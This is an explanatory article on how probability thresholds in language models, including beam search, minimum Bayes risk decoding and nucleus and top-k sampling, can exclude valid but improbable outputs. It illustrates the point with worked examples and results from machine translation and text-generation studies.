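# How likelihood thresholds in language models exclude valid but improbable responses

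## What a likelihood gate is and why a valid answer can fall below it

A language model is a computer system that predicts the next word of a text from the words before it. It assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and combining the probabilities of successive words gives the probability of a whole sentence or answer. Engineers use these probabilities to help decide which words a chatbot may produce, which web pages go into the next model's training data, how far further training may move a model from where it began and, in some safety proposals, which outputs to withhold from the user. Each of these uses puts improbable responses at a disadvantage, even when they are right. A grammatical sentence in a rarely written dialect or a true new hypothesis can get the same low score as a plain mistake.

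### From tokens to whole responses

Models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin's *Speech and Language Processing* (2026), a model given the opening "So long and thanks for" assigns the next token a probability of 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that". After "all" is added, the model computes new probabilities of 0.77 for "the", 0.17 for "your", 0.04 for "our" and 0.02 for "of". To generate text, the model draws a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats.

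The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given everything before it. For a prompt x and a response y of N tokens:

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_N | x, y₁, …, y_N₋₁)

So "all the" has probability 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34, and "all our" has 0.44 × 0.04, or about 0.018. Long products are unwieldy, so researchers usually take the logarithm, called the log-likelihood. Using natural logarithms, it is −1.08 for "all the" and −4.04 for "all our". To get the perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, they divide the log-likelihood by the number of tokens, drop the minus sign and take the exponential. The perplexity is 1.7 for "all the" and 7.5 for "all our"; a perplexity of 7.5 corresponds to an even choice among 7.5 tokens at each step. "Thanks for all our evenings together" is good English, but "all our"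 is about nineteen times less probable here than "all the".

A base model has learned only to predict text. Developers usually train it further, to follow instructions or to score well with human raters. They often keep a frozen copy as a reference model and use its probabilities as the standard of comparison. A low-prior response is one that the pretrained model considers improbable before any reward or check is applied.

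### Hard and soft gates

A likelihood gate is any rule that admits, blocks or discounts an output according to the probability a model gives it. A hard gate blocks every output below a threshold, while a soft gate only penalizes such outputs or makes them rarer.

*When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) describes both kinds for the choice of the next token. The hard kind, truncation, sets the probability of some tokens to zero and rescales the rest. The soft kind, lowering the temperature, raises every probability to a power greater than one and then rescales, so unlikely tokens become rarer but remain possible. With the four words above and a power of 4, the chance of "that" drops from 8% to about 0.08%, or one draw in 1,200. Keeping only the top two words reduces it to zero. This difference is hardly noticeable in ten responses, but it starts to matter with ten thousand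 and an independent way to recognise a good one.

Likelihood gates appear in four main places. When a model generates text, nucleus sampling keeps only the most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches a set threshold. When developers assemble training data, a filter can score each web page with a model and drop the pages that score badly. In training against a reference model, a KL penalty penalizes the new model for departing from the reference model's probabilities, which makes improbable responses harder to learn. Some safety proposals would block a finished output if a trusted model gives it too low a probability.

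The unit a gate is applied to matters as well as the threshold. When a hard gate is applied to each token, a response passes only if every token passes. If each token independently had a 99% chance of passing, a 200-token response would pass about 13% of the time. This is a rough guide at best, because exclusions within a passage can depend on one another, as *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) points out.

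### Four ways to a low probability

A response is valid if it is correct, or acceptable to competent speakers or experts, regardless of its probability. Several factors, alone or together, can lower that probability.

The most obvious is that the training data contain little like it. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, model a sentence as a message that a speaker expresses with or without a grammatical slip. The probability of a grammatical sentence is then roughly

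P(sentence) ≈ P(message) × P(no slip | message)

and an unusual message lowers the total just as a likely slip does. "Cordelia went to the store" is less probable than "He went to the store" because few people are called Cordelia. By the same logic the ungrammatical "He went to the store herself" can outscore "Cordelia went to the store herself". Rare spellings, rare grammar and rare methods of proof suffer in the same way as rare names.

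Even without an explicit gate, a model's own probabilities can work as a soft one. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted that models would do worse when the correct answer is an improbable string, even on tasks where a fixed rule determines the answer, such as decoding a simple cipher. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were probable sentences and 13% when they were improbable strings of words. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) found a similar gap in OpenAI's o1, an early model trained to reason at length, whose accuracy fell from 92% on the most probable messages to 47% on the least probable. Both models are old now, but pretraining still consists of next-token prediction.

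A valid answer can fall below a likelihood gate when it can be worded in many ways. Probabilities must sum to one, so the answer's probability is split among its wordings. Suppose ten equally good wordings of the right answer each have a probability of 0.05, for a total of 0.5, while one wrong answer has 0.08. A gate at 0.06 would admit the wrong answer and block all ten wordings of the right one, even though the right answer is about six times as likely overall.

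Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, found this effect in multiple-choice tests. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 gave "USA" a higher probability than "Canada". When the researchers rewrote the first option as "U.S. of A.", "Canada" became more probable. Their correction divides each option's probability by the probability it has after a neutral lead-in such as "the answer is:", so that a rare wording no longer lowers an option's score. With the largest GPT-3, accuracy on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, rose from 33.2% under raw probability to 58.0%. But on the easy questions of another school-science set, it fell from 73.5% to 63.3%, so competition can't fully explain low scores. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that competition cannot have changed the model's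 choice if all the strings outside the listed options together have less probability than the gap between the top two options.

A likelihood gate can exclude valid answers even when the model's probabilities are accurate. If sixty words would be acceptable at some point in a sentence and a rule keeps only the fifty most probable, it excludes at least ten acceptable words. Garcés Arias and colleagues make this argument in general form.

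A valid response can fall below the gate because it is long, since its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If every token has probability 0.5, a ten-token response has a probability of about one in a thousand, and a hundred-token response about 8 in 10³¹. Hu and colleagues note that grammatical sentences have no maximum length and that a language model gives every string a nonzero probability, so infinitely many grammatical sentences score below any given ungrammatical one.

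Perplexity averages over tokens and so removes this effect, but it creates another problem. In *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024) prove that the log-perplexity of a long text generated by a model approaches the average entropy of the model's next-token distributions, which is the average surprise expected under its own probabilities. Texts with this property form a vanishingly small share of all grammatical texts. A gate that accepted only texts near the model's typical perplexity would therefore exclude almost all grammatical texts of that length, although most of them are texts nobody would want to write.

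Finally, the model's probability estimate may be wrong. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, built an artificial language whose probabilities they knew. They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million web sentences, treated its output as the language, and trained new models on samples of that output. The new models underestimated the probability of well-formed sequences, and the shortfall grew as the sequences became rarer. They also overestimated the probability of sequences scrambled with random edits. Training on 30 million sequences reduced the shortfall, but then progress levelled off.

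A model can also give a word a much lower probability than the share of people who choose it. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) used 3,085 unfinished sentences, each with next-word guesses from at least a hundred people. Pythia-2.8B matched those guesses best among the small open models they tried, but it gave a probability of only about 0.25 to words that about three in four people chose.

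Part of the error may come from how models are built. The last layer computes a score for every token in a large vocabulary (50,257 tokens in GPT-2) from a much shorter list of numbers, so it cannot produce every possible pattern of probabilities. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes this "softmax bottleneck" as one source of error among probably many.

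### The two errors of a gate

A likelihood gate can block valid outputs and admit bad ones. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) analyze this kind of gate formally in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. They divide all plausible outputs into valid ones and errors, and turn a base model into a classifier that labels an output valid if its probability exceeds one divided by the number of possible errors. They test this classifier on a mixture of half valid text and half random errors. If possible errors far outnumber valid outputs and the model is well calibrated, they prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least about twice the classifier's misclassification rate. A base model therefore makes the most errors where its probabilities are a poor guide to validity, which is also where a likelihood gate can help least.

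Hu and colleagues pooled grammatical and ungrammatical English sentences and measured how often models scored a random grammatical sentence above a random ungrammatical one. Chance would give 0.5 and perfect separation 1. Neither GPT-2 nor Llama-3-70B got above 0.75, even after corrections for length and word frequency. On matched pairs that differ in a single error, the models scored the grammatical sentence higher about 80% of the time, so their probabilities do reflect grammar. But a single cutoff across unrelated sentences mixes the effect of grammar with everything else that affects probability.

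*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple linear classifier on a language model's internal states, using ordinary English sentences and corrupted copies of them. The classifier separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences better than probability did. On Swedish, which was not in its training set, the classifier scored 0.83 with Gemma-2-9B, compared with 0.66 for probability. Probability was better at distinguishing sentences that differed only in plausibility.

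Whether more probable answers are more often correct depends on which answers are compared. Across different questions in a benchmark, Zenn and Geiping often found that they were, and the relation was strong on a set of mathematics problems. Among 32 answers to the same question, the correlation between probability and correctness scattered evenly around zero on most benchmarks, with mathematics again the exception. The models they tested were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Still, there is little evidence that probability is a good basis for a gate that picks among answers to the same question.

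There is still a real case for using gates. LeBrun and colleagues found that models assign too much probability to scrambled text, so a model's improbable outputs contain more junk than the improbable part of the language itself. Finlayson and colleagues prove that if a model never underestimates a token's probability by more than a known factor, a high enough threshold removes every token that could not truly occur, but it also removes some that could. No threshold can discard a bad token and keep a good one if the bad token has the higher probability.

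An invented example shows how the two errors trade off. The numbers are illustrative and come from no experiment. A model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 640 are valid and 360 bad:

- 600 have a perplexity below 10, and 540 of these are valid.
- 200 lie between 10 and 30, and 80 of these are valid.
- 200 lie above 30, and 20 of these are valid.

Suppose also that 50 of the 640 valid outputs are unusual in form or method. Five fall in the lowest perplexity band, 25 in the middle and 20 in the highest.

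| Gate (illustrative) | Valid admitted | Bad admitted | Bad share of admitted | Valid blocked | Unusual valid blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 640 | 360 | 36% | 0 | 0 of 50 |
| Loose: block above 30 | 620 | 180 | 22.5% | 20 | 20 of 50 |
| Strict: block above 10 | 540 | 60 | 10% | 100 | 45 of 50 |

The loose gate seems worthwhile, since it removes nine bad outputs for every valid one. Tightening it removes another 120 bad outputs but also 80 valid ones, and whether that is worth it depends on how much harm each kind of error does. The strict gate removes about 16% of valid outputs overall, but 90% of the unusual ones and only 9% of the rest. An evaluation that reported only the average would not show this difference. A soft gate that let through one in ten of the outputs above 30 would admit, on average, 2 valid ones and 18 bad ones. The ratio of valid to bad outputs in that band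 would stay the same, and only a test of something other than probability could improve it.

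## Beam search in machine translation and the most probable sentence

For years, machine translation systems chose their output by searching for the most probable translation of each sentence. This is the strictest possible likelihood threshold, because it excludes every translation except the most probable one (the mode), however good the others are. No system can check every candidate, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are more possible translations of up to 20 tokens than atoms in the observable universe (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019, *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*). Engineers therefore use a shortcut called beam search.

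### How beam search works

The simplest shortcut, greedy decoding, takes the most probable next token at every step. Beam search instead keeps several partial translations, and their number is the beam width. At each step it extends each partial translation with every token in the vocabulary and keeps only the most probable results, up to the beam width. It stops when the best translation it holds is complete.

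Suppose a system is translating "De nada", a Spanish reply to "thank you", and every translation has two words. The probabilities here are invented.

| First word | Best second word | Probability of both |
|---|---|---|
| "No" (0.40) | "problem" (0.50) | 0.20 |
| "My" (0.35) | "pleasure" (0.60) | 0.21 |
| "You're" (0.25) | "welcome" (0.96) | 0.24 |

Greedy decoding starts with "No" and returns "No problem". Beam search with a width of 2 keeps "No" and "My", drops "You're", and returns "My pleasure". With a width of 3, it finds the most probable translation, "You're welcome". All three translations are good, but a width of 2 misses the most probable one because its first word ranks third and beam search never returns to a partial translation it has dropped. Whether a partial translation survives each step therefore depends on its rank against its competitors.

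*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) says that a beam width of two to five is usually sufficient for current models, and that sampling is now more common for open-ended text.

### The empty translation

Past a certain width, a wider beam produces worse translations, even though it finds more probable ones. In *Noisy-Channel Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) list the typical results as empty outputs, repeated phrases and copies of the source sentence.

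Stahlberg and Byrne went further, using a search that is guaranteed to find the mode, the most probable translation. It relies on the fact that adding a token always lowers a translation's probability. Beam search first supplies one complete translation, and the program can then discard any partial translation that is already less probable. They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences with an English–German Transformer, the type of neural network that today's language models also use. BLEU measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

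| Search method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The most probable translation was empty for more than half the sentences. Beam search did well only because it usually failed to find it. Even with a beam width of 100, the search missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences. With a larger and better Transformer, the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of sentences.

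Length explains much of this. If the empty string has a probability of 0.001, and each token of a good 20-token translation has a probability of 0.7, the good translation has a probability of only about 0.0008. In the experiment, the most probable translation was empty for nearly every sentence of more than 40 tokens. Dividing the log-likelihood by the length fixed the extreme shortness, but exact search then scored 36.4 BLEU on a subset of the sentences, compared with 37.0 for ordinary beam search.

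Stahlberg and Byrne blamed the model, but Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, put at least part of the blame on the search for the mode, the most probable translation. A mode can be a poor guide to its distribution, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates with repeated random draws. If a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the most probable sequence of 100 tosses is 100 heads, but its chance is about one in five billion, and a typical sequence has about 20 tails.

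Eikema and Aziz trained models to translate between English and each of German, Sinhala and Nepali, in both directions. For each test sentence, they drew 1,000 translations at random from the model's probability distribution. On sentences held out from the training data, the samples covered between 16% and 58% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair and direction. On Sinhala and Nepali test sets from outside the training domain, they covered less than 1%, and the beam search output was among the 1,000 samples for only 5% to 8% of sentences. The empty string, when it appeared at all, came up about once per 1,000 draws. In most comparisons, the samples matched human translations in length, vocabulary and word order better than beam search output did.

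Single random samples still scored lower than beam search on METEOR, another measure of overlap with a human translation. On the outside test sets, the samples averaged 22.4 and beam search averaged 28.6. The model's distribution was realistic as a whole, but it included many mediocre translations, and beam search avoided many of them.

Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, show that even a perfect model's most probable output, its mode, can be useless. Suppose a scientific paper has 2¹⁰⁰ equally good possible abstracts, but a few training examples contain one of ten junk strings instead. If the share of junk is more than about 8 in 10³⁰, each junk string is more probable than any single good abstract. Sampling from the model would almost never produce junk, but a search for the mode would always return it.

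Scattered errors have the opposite effect. If writers misspell one word in ten at random, a sampled 100-word story has ten misspellings on average, and only about one sample in 38,000 has none. The most probable story has no misspellings. This is a reason to search for the most probable output, as long as bad outputs are more varied than good ones.

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, an open language model from 2023. Its mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. Two versions trained further on instructions had empty modes for 16% and 7.7%. When the original model's mode was not empty, the prompt usually asked for a single fact. Open-ended prompts have many good answers that split the probability between them, as "USA" and its variants did in the multiple-choice tests of Holtzman and colleagues. An empty mode is therefore not enough to show that the older translation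 models were flawed, though they may still have had errors.

### Rare words and pronouns

Searching for the most probable sentence also affects ordinary word choice. Suppose human translators use a rarer synonym a fifth of the time, and a model has learned this frequency exactly. Random samples will contain the synonym a fifth of the time. But if the model gives it a probability of 0.2 on every occasion, greedy decoding will never use it.

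Vanmassenhove (2019), in *Lost in Translation*, measured how much vocabulary machine translation loses compared with human translation. In a follow-up, *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) trained three kinds of system on about 1.5 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. The systems then translated the source sentences they had trained on, which should have been the easiest possible test. Words outside the 2,000 most common made up 13.61% of the original French and 11.75% of the Transformer's French, a drop of about a seventh. A pre-neural system lost just as much. The comparison did not vary the decoding method, so it can't separate the effect of search from that of training.

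*Decoding and Diversity in Machine Translation* (Roberts, Liang and colleagues, 2020) compares sampling with beam search in translation from German into English. It measures how often the output had "she" or "her" where the human translation did. Sampling recovered 35% of the cases of "she" and 33% of "her", while beam search recovered 4% and 2%. These figures overstate the effect of beam search, because the two methods did not use the same model. To give both the same BLEU score, the researchers stopped training the beam-search model after a third of one pass through the data, and a barely trained model may favour common pronouns whichever method is used.

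The second comparison is more convincing. With fully trained models, moving from random sampling towards search shifted pronouns towards whichever gender was more common in the training data. This was the masculine in English and the feminine in German, where "sie" also means "they" and "you".

Comparing human usage with the model's samples, and those samples with the final output, can separate the two sources of bias. Suppose human translators would use "she" in 40% of ambiguous sentences, and a model gives "she" a probability of 0.3 and "he" 0.7 in each of them. Sampling would produce "she" 30% of the time, ten percentage points less than human translators. Always choosing the more probable pronoun would never produce "she", losing the other thirty points. Switching back to sampling would recover only those thirty.

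Gender bias persists in recent systems. *Gender Bias in MT for a Genderless Language* (2026) tested translation from Basque, which does not mark gender, into languages that do. Every system, including the large language models, preferred masculine forms for occupations beyond the real imbalances in who does those jobs. *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation* (2026) measures the gender a model assumes when the source gives no clue. Instruction tuning weakened that assumption, which suggests that at least part of the bias is in the model and that no decoder could fully remove it.

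*Improving Term Evaluation in Machine Translation* (2026) compared English–French translations and found that human translators of academic prose varied their technical terms more than four medium-size language models did, often for reasons of meaning. In transcripts, however, the models varied their terms more than the humans did. Forcing the models to use a glossary's preferred terms made them more accurate and consistent but removed acceptable variation.

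Standard quality metrics can easily miss such losses. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that diversity is not a property of a single translation, and that these metrics were never designed to detect its loss. The loss can matter a good deal when translations become training data for another model. *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) found that training texts made from ten sampled translations per sentence resembled native text more than texts made from single beam-search translations, even when the beam-search texts started from more source sentences.

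### Choosing the translation that agrees with the others

Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding drops the search for the mode. The system samples a set of translations, compares each with all the others, and returns the one with the highest average similarity:

y* = the candidate h with the largest (1/S) × [u(h, y₁) + u(h, y₂) + … + u(h, y_S)]

Here y₁ to y_S are the samples and u is a similarity score. If u is 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise, the rule picks the most frequent sample, which is the mode given enough samples. If u also gives partial credit for inexact matches, similar translations raise each other's scores.

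The French sentence "Il pleut des cordes" means that it is raining very hard. Candidate A is "It is raining heavily", B is "It is raining hard" and C is the empty string. Suppose A and B have a similarity of 0.8 to each other and 0 to C, and each candidate has a similarity of 1 to itself. With the invented probabilities below, A scores 0.35 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.40 × 0 = 0.55. In the last column, C is instead "It's bucketing down", which is good British English but has a similarity of only 0.1 to A and B.

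| Candidate | Probability | Score if C is empty | Score if C is "It's bucketing down" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "It is raining heavily" | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| B: "It is raining hard" | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

MBR rejects C, the most probable candidate, whether C is empty or is a valid translation worded unlike the others. Rejecting it is right only when it is empty. If C had a probability of 0.02, its score would be even lower, at about 0.12.

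Müller and Sennrich (2021), in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation*, put copies of the source sentence into the training data as fake translations. When about 10% of the examples were copies, beam search produced copies about half the time, and minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding did so less than 10% of the time. MBR still used rare words too seldom, though it did better than beam search. Müller and Sennrich attribute this to rare words seldom appearing in the samples MBR compares, so a translation containing one resembles few of the others. MBR did not generally beat beam search on overall quality in their tests.

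A similarity score that counted "bucketing down" as a paraphrase would solve the problem in the example. Learned scores can match some paraphrases, but they also miss some errors. With COMET, a widely used neural metric, MBR made more mistakes in numbers and names than beam search did, according to *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022).

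The pull towards consensus is a bigger problem where good answers are of different types. *Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) describes a customer-service model that must answer a complaint about a router with either repair steps or a draft email, but not both. Standard MBR picked a response that mixed the two. In 3,000 constructed test cases, MBR's choice was also the best of its own type, such as the best list or the best question, in 36% of cases with one common similarity score and 48% with another. Changing the score to count mainly similarity between candidates of the same type improved the results. This would help a minority type with several samples, but not a candidate that is the only one of its type.

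*Optimal Policy Minimum Bayesian Risk* (2025) points out that majority voting among a reasoning model's answers is also a form of MBR, with exact match on the final answer as the similarity score. Zenn and Geiping found that plain majority voting generally beat voting weighted by each response's probability. Under either method, a correct answer that only one sample reaches will normally lose the vote.

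### Current language models

The most probable translation is still a poor target for language models that translate, although nobody seems to have run exact searches on the newest ones. Wu, Lei and Monz (2025), in *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, tested a 7-billion-parameter translation model. Beam search did worse than drawing ten samples and having a separate quality model choose the best. They then used about 2,000 English source sentences to train the translator so that its probabilities rose and fell with the quality model's scores. After that, beam search did about as well as choosing the best of 100 samples. In a human evaluation of 200 English–Chinese translations, the retrained model did better on 106 and worse on 32. So searching for probable translations can work well if probability tracks quality, but which translations the search excludes then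 depends on how the quality model scores unusual ones.

Results elsewhere are mixed. In *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026), widening the beam to 7 helped roughly half the languages. On reasoning problems, Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, tested search guided by perplexity in three 7-billion-parameter models and found no benefit at any width they tried. They attribute this to noise in the scores, which makes a wider search more likely to include a bad path that is scored too highly.

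The choice of decoder also matters less for many current models. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) reports that different decoding settings changed the benchmark performance of aligned models by less than 10%, compared with up to 31% for base models. It attributes this to alignment training, which had concentrated the probability on fewer continuations.

MBR remains in use but requires a lot of computation. In *Theoretical Guarantees for Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain assumptions, MBR's shortfall from the best choice shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. Halving the shortfall therefore takes four times as many samples and, if the system compares every pair, sixteen times as many comparisons.

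In *When is more search useful?*, Garcia Gilabert, Sennrich and Martins (2026) generated 1,024 candidate translations per sentence with current open models. For one of these models, about 60% of sentences reached at least 95% of their possible gain by 128 candidates, while many of the rest kept improving. Even this large pool excluded any translation that needed a token with a probability below 0.5%, because the sampling method removed those tokens.

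## Nucleus sampling and the words human writers choose

Sampling tokens at random avoids the empty and repetitive outputs that come from searching for the most probable text, but it occasionally produces a token that makes no sense. Engineers have therefore usually removed the least probable tokens before each draw. The two best-known methods are top-k sampling, which keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, and nucleus (or top-p) sampling, which keeps the most probable tokens that together make up a fixed share of the probability. Both apply a hard cutoff to individual tokens, which excludes some words that people actually use.

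### How the two rules work

Suppose a model is continuing the sentence "In the garden we saw a". The second column gives invented probabilities, and the last two give the probabilities after each rule has removed some words.

| Next word | Probability | Running total | Top-k, k = 3 | Nucleus, p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "bird" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| "cat" | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.22 |
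| "fox" | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.16 |
| "squirrel" | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.11 |
| "hedgehog" | 0.08 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.09 |
| "robin" | 0.06 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.06 |
| "toad" | 0.04 | 0.93 | 0 | 0.04 |
| "wren" | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0 | 0 |
| All others together | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |

Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable words. With k = 3, it keeps "bird", "cat" and "fox", which have a total probability of 0.65. It divides each probability by 0.65 so that they sum to one, and then draws a word.

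Nucleus sampling goes down the same list, adding up the probabilities, and stops once the total reaches p. With p = 0.9, the total through "robin" is only 0.89, so the rule also keeps "toad", which brings it to 0.93. It then divides the kept probabilities by 0.93 and draws from those words. Neither rule can produce "wren", although a wren is an ordinary thing to see in a garden.

Nucleus sampling and top-k differ most when the model is nearly certain. Suppose that after "Once upon a" the model gives "time" a probability of 0.95. Nucleus sampling keeps only "time", while top-k with k = 3 also keeps two other words, however poorly they fit. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced nucleus sampling to address this problem in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They argued that any fixed k is too small where many words would fit and too large where only one or two would. But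 in this example, nucleus sampling could never produce "Once upon a midnight dreary", the opening words of Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven".

### Why engineers remove the tail

Holtzman and colleagues used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model, to generate 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens that continued the openings of web pages. One prompt was a news story about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes. Beam search kept repeating the name of a Mexican university, while unrestricted sampling produced "Bolivian Cavalleros" who say "Lunch, marge".

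The table gives the perplexity of each kind of text under GPT-2 Large and the share of passages that ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Unrestricted sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% |

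For the vast majority of phrases Holtzman and colleagues tried, each repetition made another repetition more probable. Human text is much less predictable than beam search output, and they suggest that this is because people avoid stating the obvious. If so, larger models trained in the same way would not solve the problem, since next-word prediction rewards the predictable choice.

Unrestricted sampling fails for a different reason. The tail of the distribution contains tens of thousands of tokens whose tiny probabilities add up to a noticeable total. If one draw in 50 produces a bad token, a 200-token passage will contain four on average, and the model has to continue from each. Holtzman and colleagues call this tail unreliable and argue that its tokens together receive too much probability. The proof by Finlayson and colleagues later gave truncation a theoretical basis.

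Holtzman and colleagues also used a combined measure of quality and diversity. It tests how well a classifier can separate human from machine text using the model's probability for the text and human ratings of how typical it seems, with a higher score meaning the two are harder to separate. Nucleus sampling scored 0.97, and top-k with k = 640 came close at 0.94. The stricter cutoff of k = 40 scored only 0.19, far below the 0.67 for unrestricted sampling.

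The 0.97 score is for a softened version of nucleus sampling, in which improbable tokens were rare but still possible. When the researchers first applied the measure, top-k and nucleus sampling both scored close to zero because they give most tokens a probability of zero. The researchers then mixed 10% of the model's original distribution back in before calculating the scores.

### How often the rules exclude a writer's word

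Garcés Arias and colleagues measured the cost of truncation directly. They took texts that people had written and checked, token by token, whether a model using each rule could have produced the writer's choice. The model reads the text up to a given point and computes its next-token probabilities. The rule then removes some tokens, and the researchers record whether the writer's actual next token is among them. For a text of T tokens:

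exclusion rate = (1/T) × (e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T)

Here e_t is 1 if the rule removes the writer's token at position t and 0 if it keeps it. If a writer had finished the garden sentence with "wren", and the rule had removed only that word, the exclusion rate for the seven-word sentence would be one in seven, or about 14%.

The study used 5,261 English texts: 1,947 samples of fiction, 1,314 Wikipedia articles and 2,000 news reports. It averaged the rates over five open base models with 1.5 to 11 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B and Falcon2-11B.

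| Setting | Fiction | News | Encyclopedia | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | 49.5% | 47.8% | 51.3% | 49.5% |
| k = 10 | 18.1% | 15.7% | 20.4% | 18.1% |
| k = 50 | 8.0% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 8.1% |
| k = 100 | 5.4% | 4.3% | 7.0% | 5.6% |
| p = 0.6 | 28.1% | 28.5% | 29.6% | 28.7% |
| p = 0.9 | 7.4% | 8.7% | 7.9% | 8.0% |
| p = 0.95 | 3.5% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.9% |
| p = 0.99 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 0.8% |

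The first row is greedy decoding, which would miss the writer's token about half the time. Writers usually choose a word the model ranks near the top, and the median rank of their token is between 1 and 2. But the mean rank is between 50 and 155, depending on the type of text, because a few of their choices rank very low.

The fiction and encyclopedia texts were probably in the models' training data, which may make these rates too low. To check that exclusion also occurs in unfamiliar text, Garcés Arias and colleagues tested a news passage from January 2026, written after all the models had finished training. At k = 10, 24.6% of the passage's tokens would have been excluded with GPT2-XL and 14.8% with Qwen2-7B, compared with an average of 15.7% for the news reports. A single passage can't show how large the effect of familiarity is.

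### The words that carry the meaning

The excluded words are mostly content words, meaning nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, names and numbers. Function words such as "the", "of" and "and" are excluded much less often. In a separate analysis of 600 passages with three smaller GPT-2 models, top-k with k = 10 excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words and 12.0% of those in function words. The exclusion rate was higher for content words for every model and every type of text.

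Increasing k to 50 reduced the exclusion rate to 24.4% for content words and 2.7% for function words. This recovered more than three-quarters of the excluded function-word tokens but only about two-fifths of the excluded content-word tokens. At k = 10, the rates were above 50% for adverbs, verbs and adjectives, and about 35% for nouns and names.

These percentages are not comparable with the five-model averages, because the GPT-2 models here are smaller and weaker. They are also based on pieces of words, so a long word can count several times. The analysis did not control for how common each word is, so the difference may largely be due to word frequency. Even then, the loss would be no smaller, because the choice between "walked" and "trudged" often matters, whereas a writer can seldom replace "the" with something more interesting.

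### What an 8% exclusion rate means

An exclusion rate of 8% is close to what nucleus sampling with p = 0.9 should produce by design, so it doesn't imply that the model has failed. The rule removes at most 10% of the probability, and usually less, because the last token it keeps tends to take the total past 0.9. If the model is well calibrated and the removed tokens have a combined probability of 8%, writers will choose one of them 8% of the time.

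Garcés Arias and colleagues reported both quantities in a further analysis that also tested three other rules. Its exclusion rates differ slightly from those above.

| Rule | Probability removed | Human tokens excluded | Average number of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k, k = 10 | 18% | 18.8% | 10 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 8% | 8.1% | 50 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 8% | 8.8% | 86 |
| Nucleus, p = 0.95 | 4% | 4.7% | 211 |
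| Fixed floor of 0.0009 | 6% | 6.7% | 44 |
| Fixed floor of 0.0003 | 4% | 4.2% | 91 |
| Adaptive floor, setting 0.0009 | 5% | 5.3% | 89 |
| Typical sampling, setting 0.9 | 8% | 8.8% | 91 |
| Typical sampling, setting 0.2 | 54% | 54.9% | 8 |

The second and third columns nearly match in every row, so a better model will still exclude nearly as many human tokens under nucleus sampling. With p = 0.9, GPT2-XL and the much newer Qwen2-7B both excluded 9.2% of human tokens. Under top-k sampling, a better model excludes fewer, because it puts more probability on its few most likely tokens.

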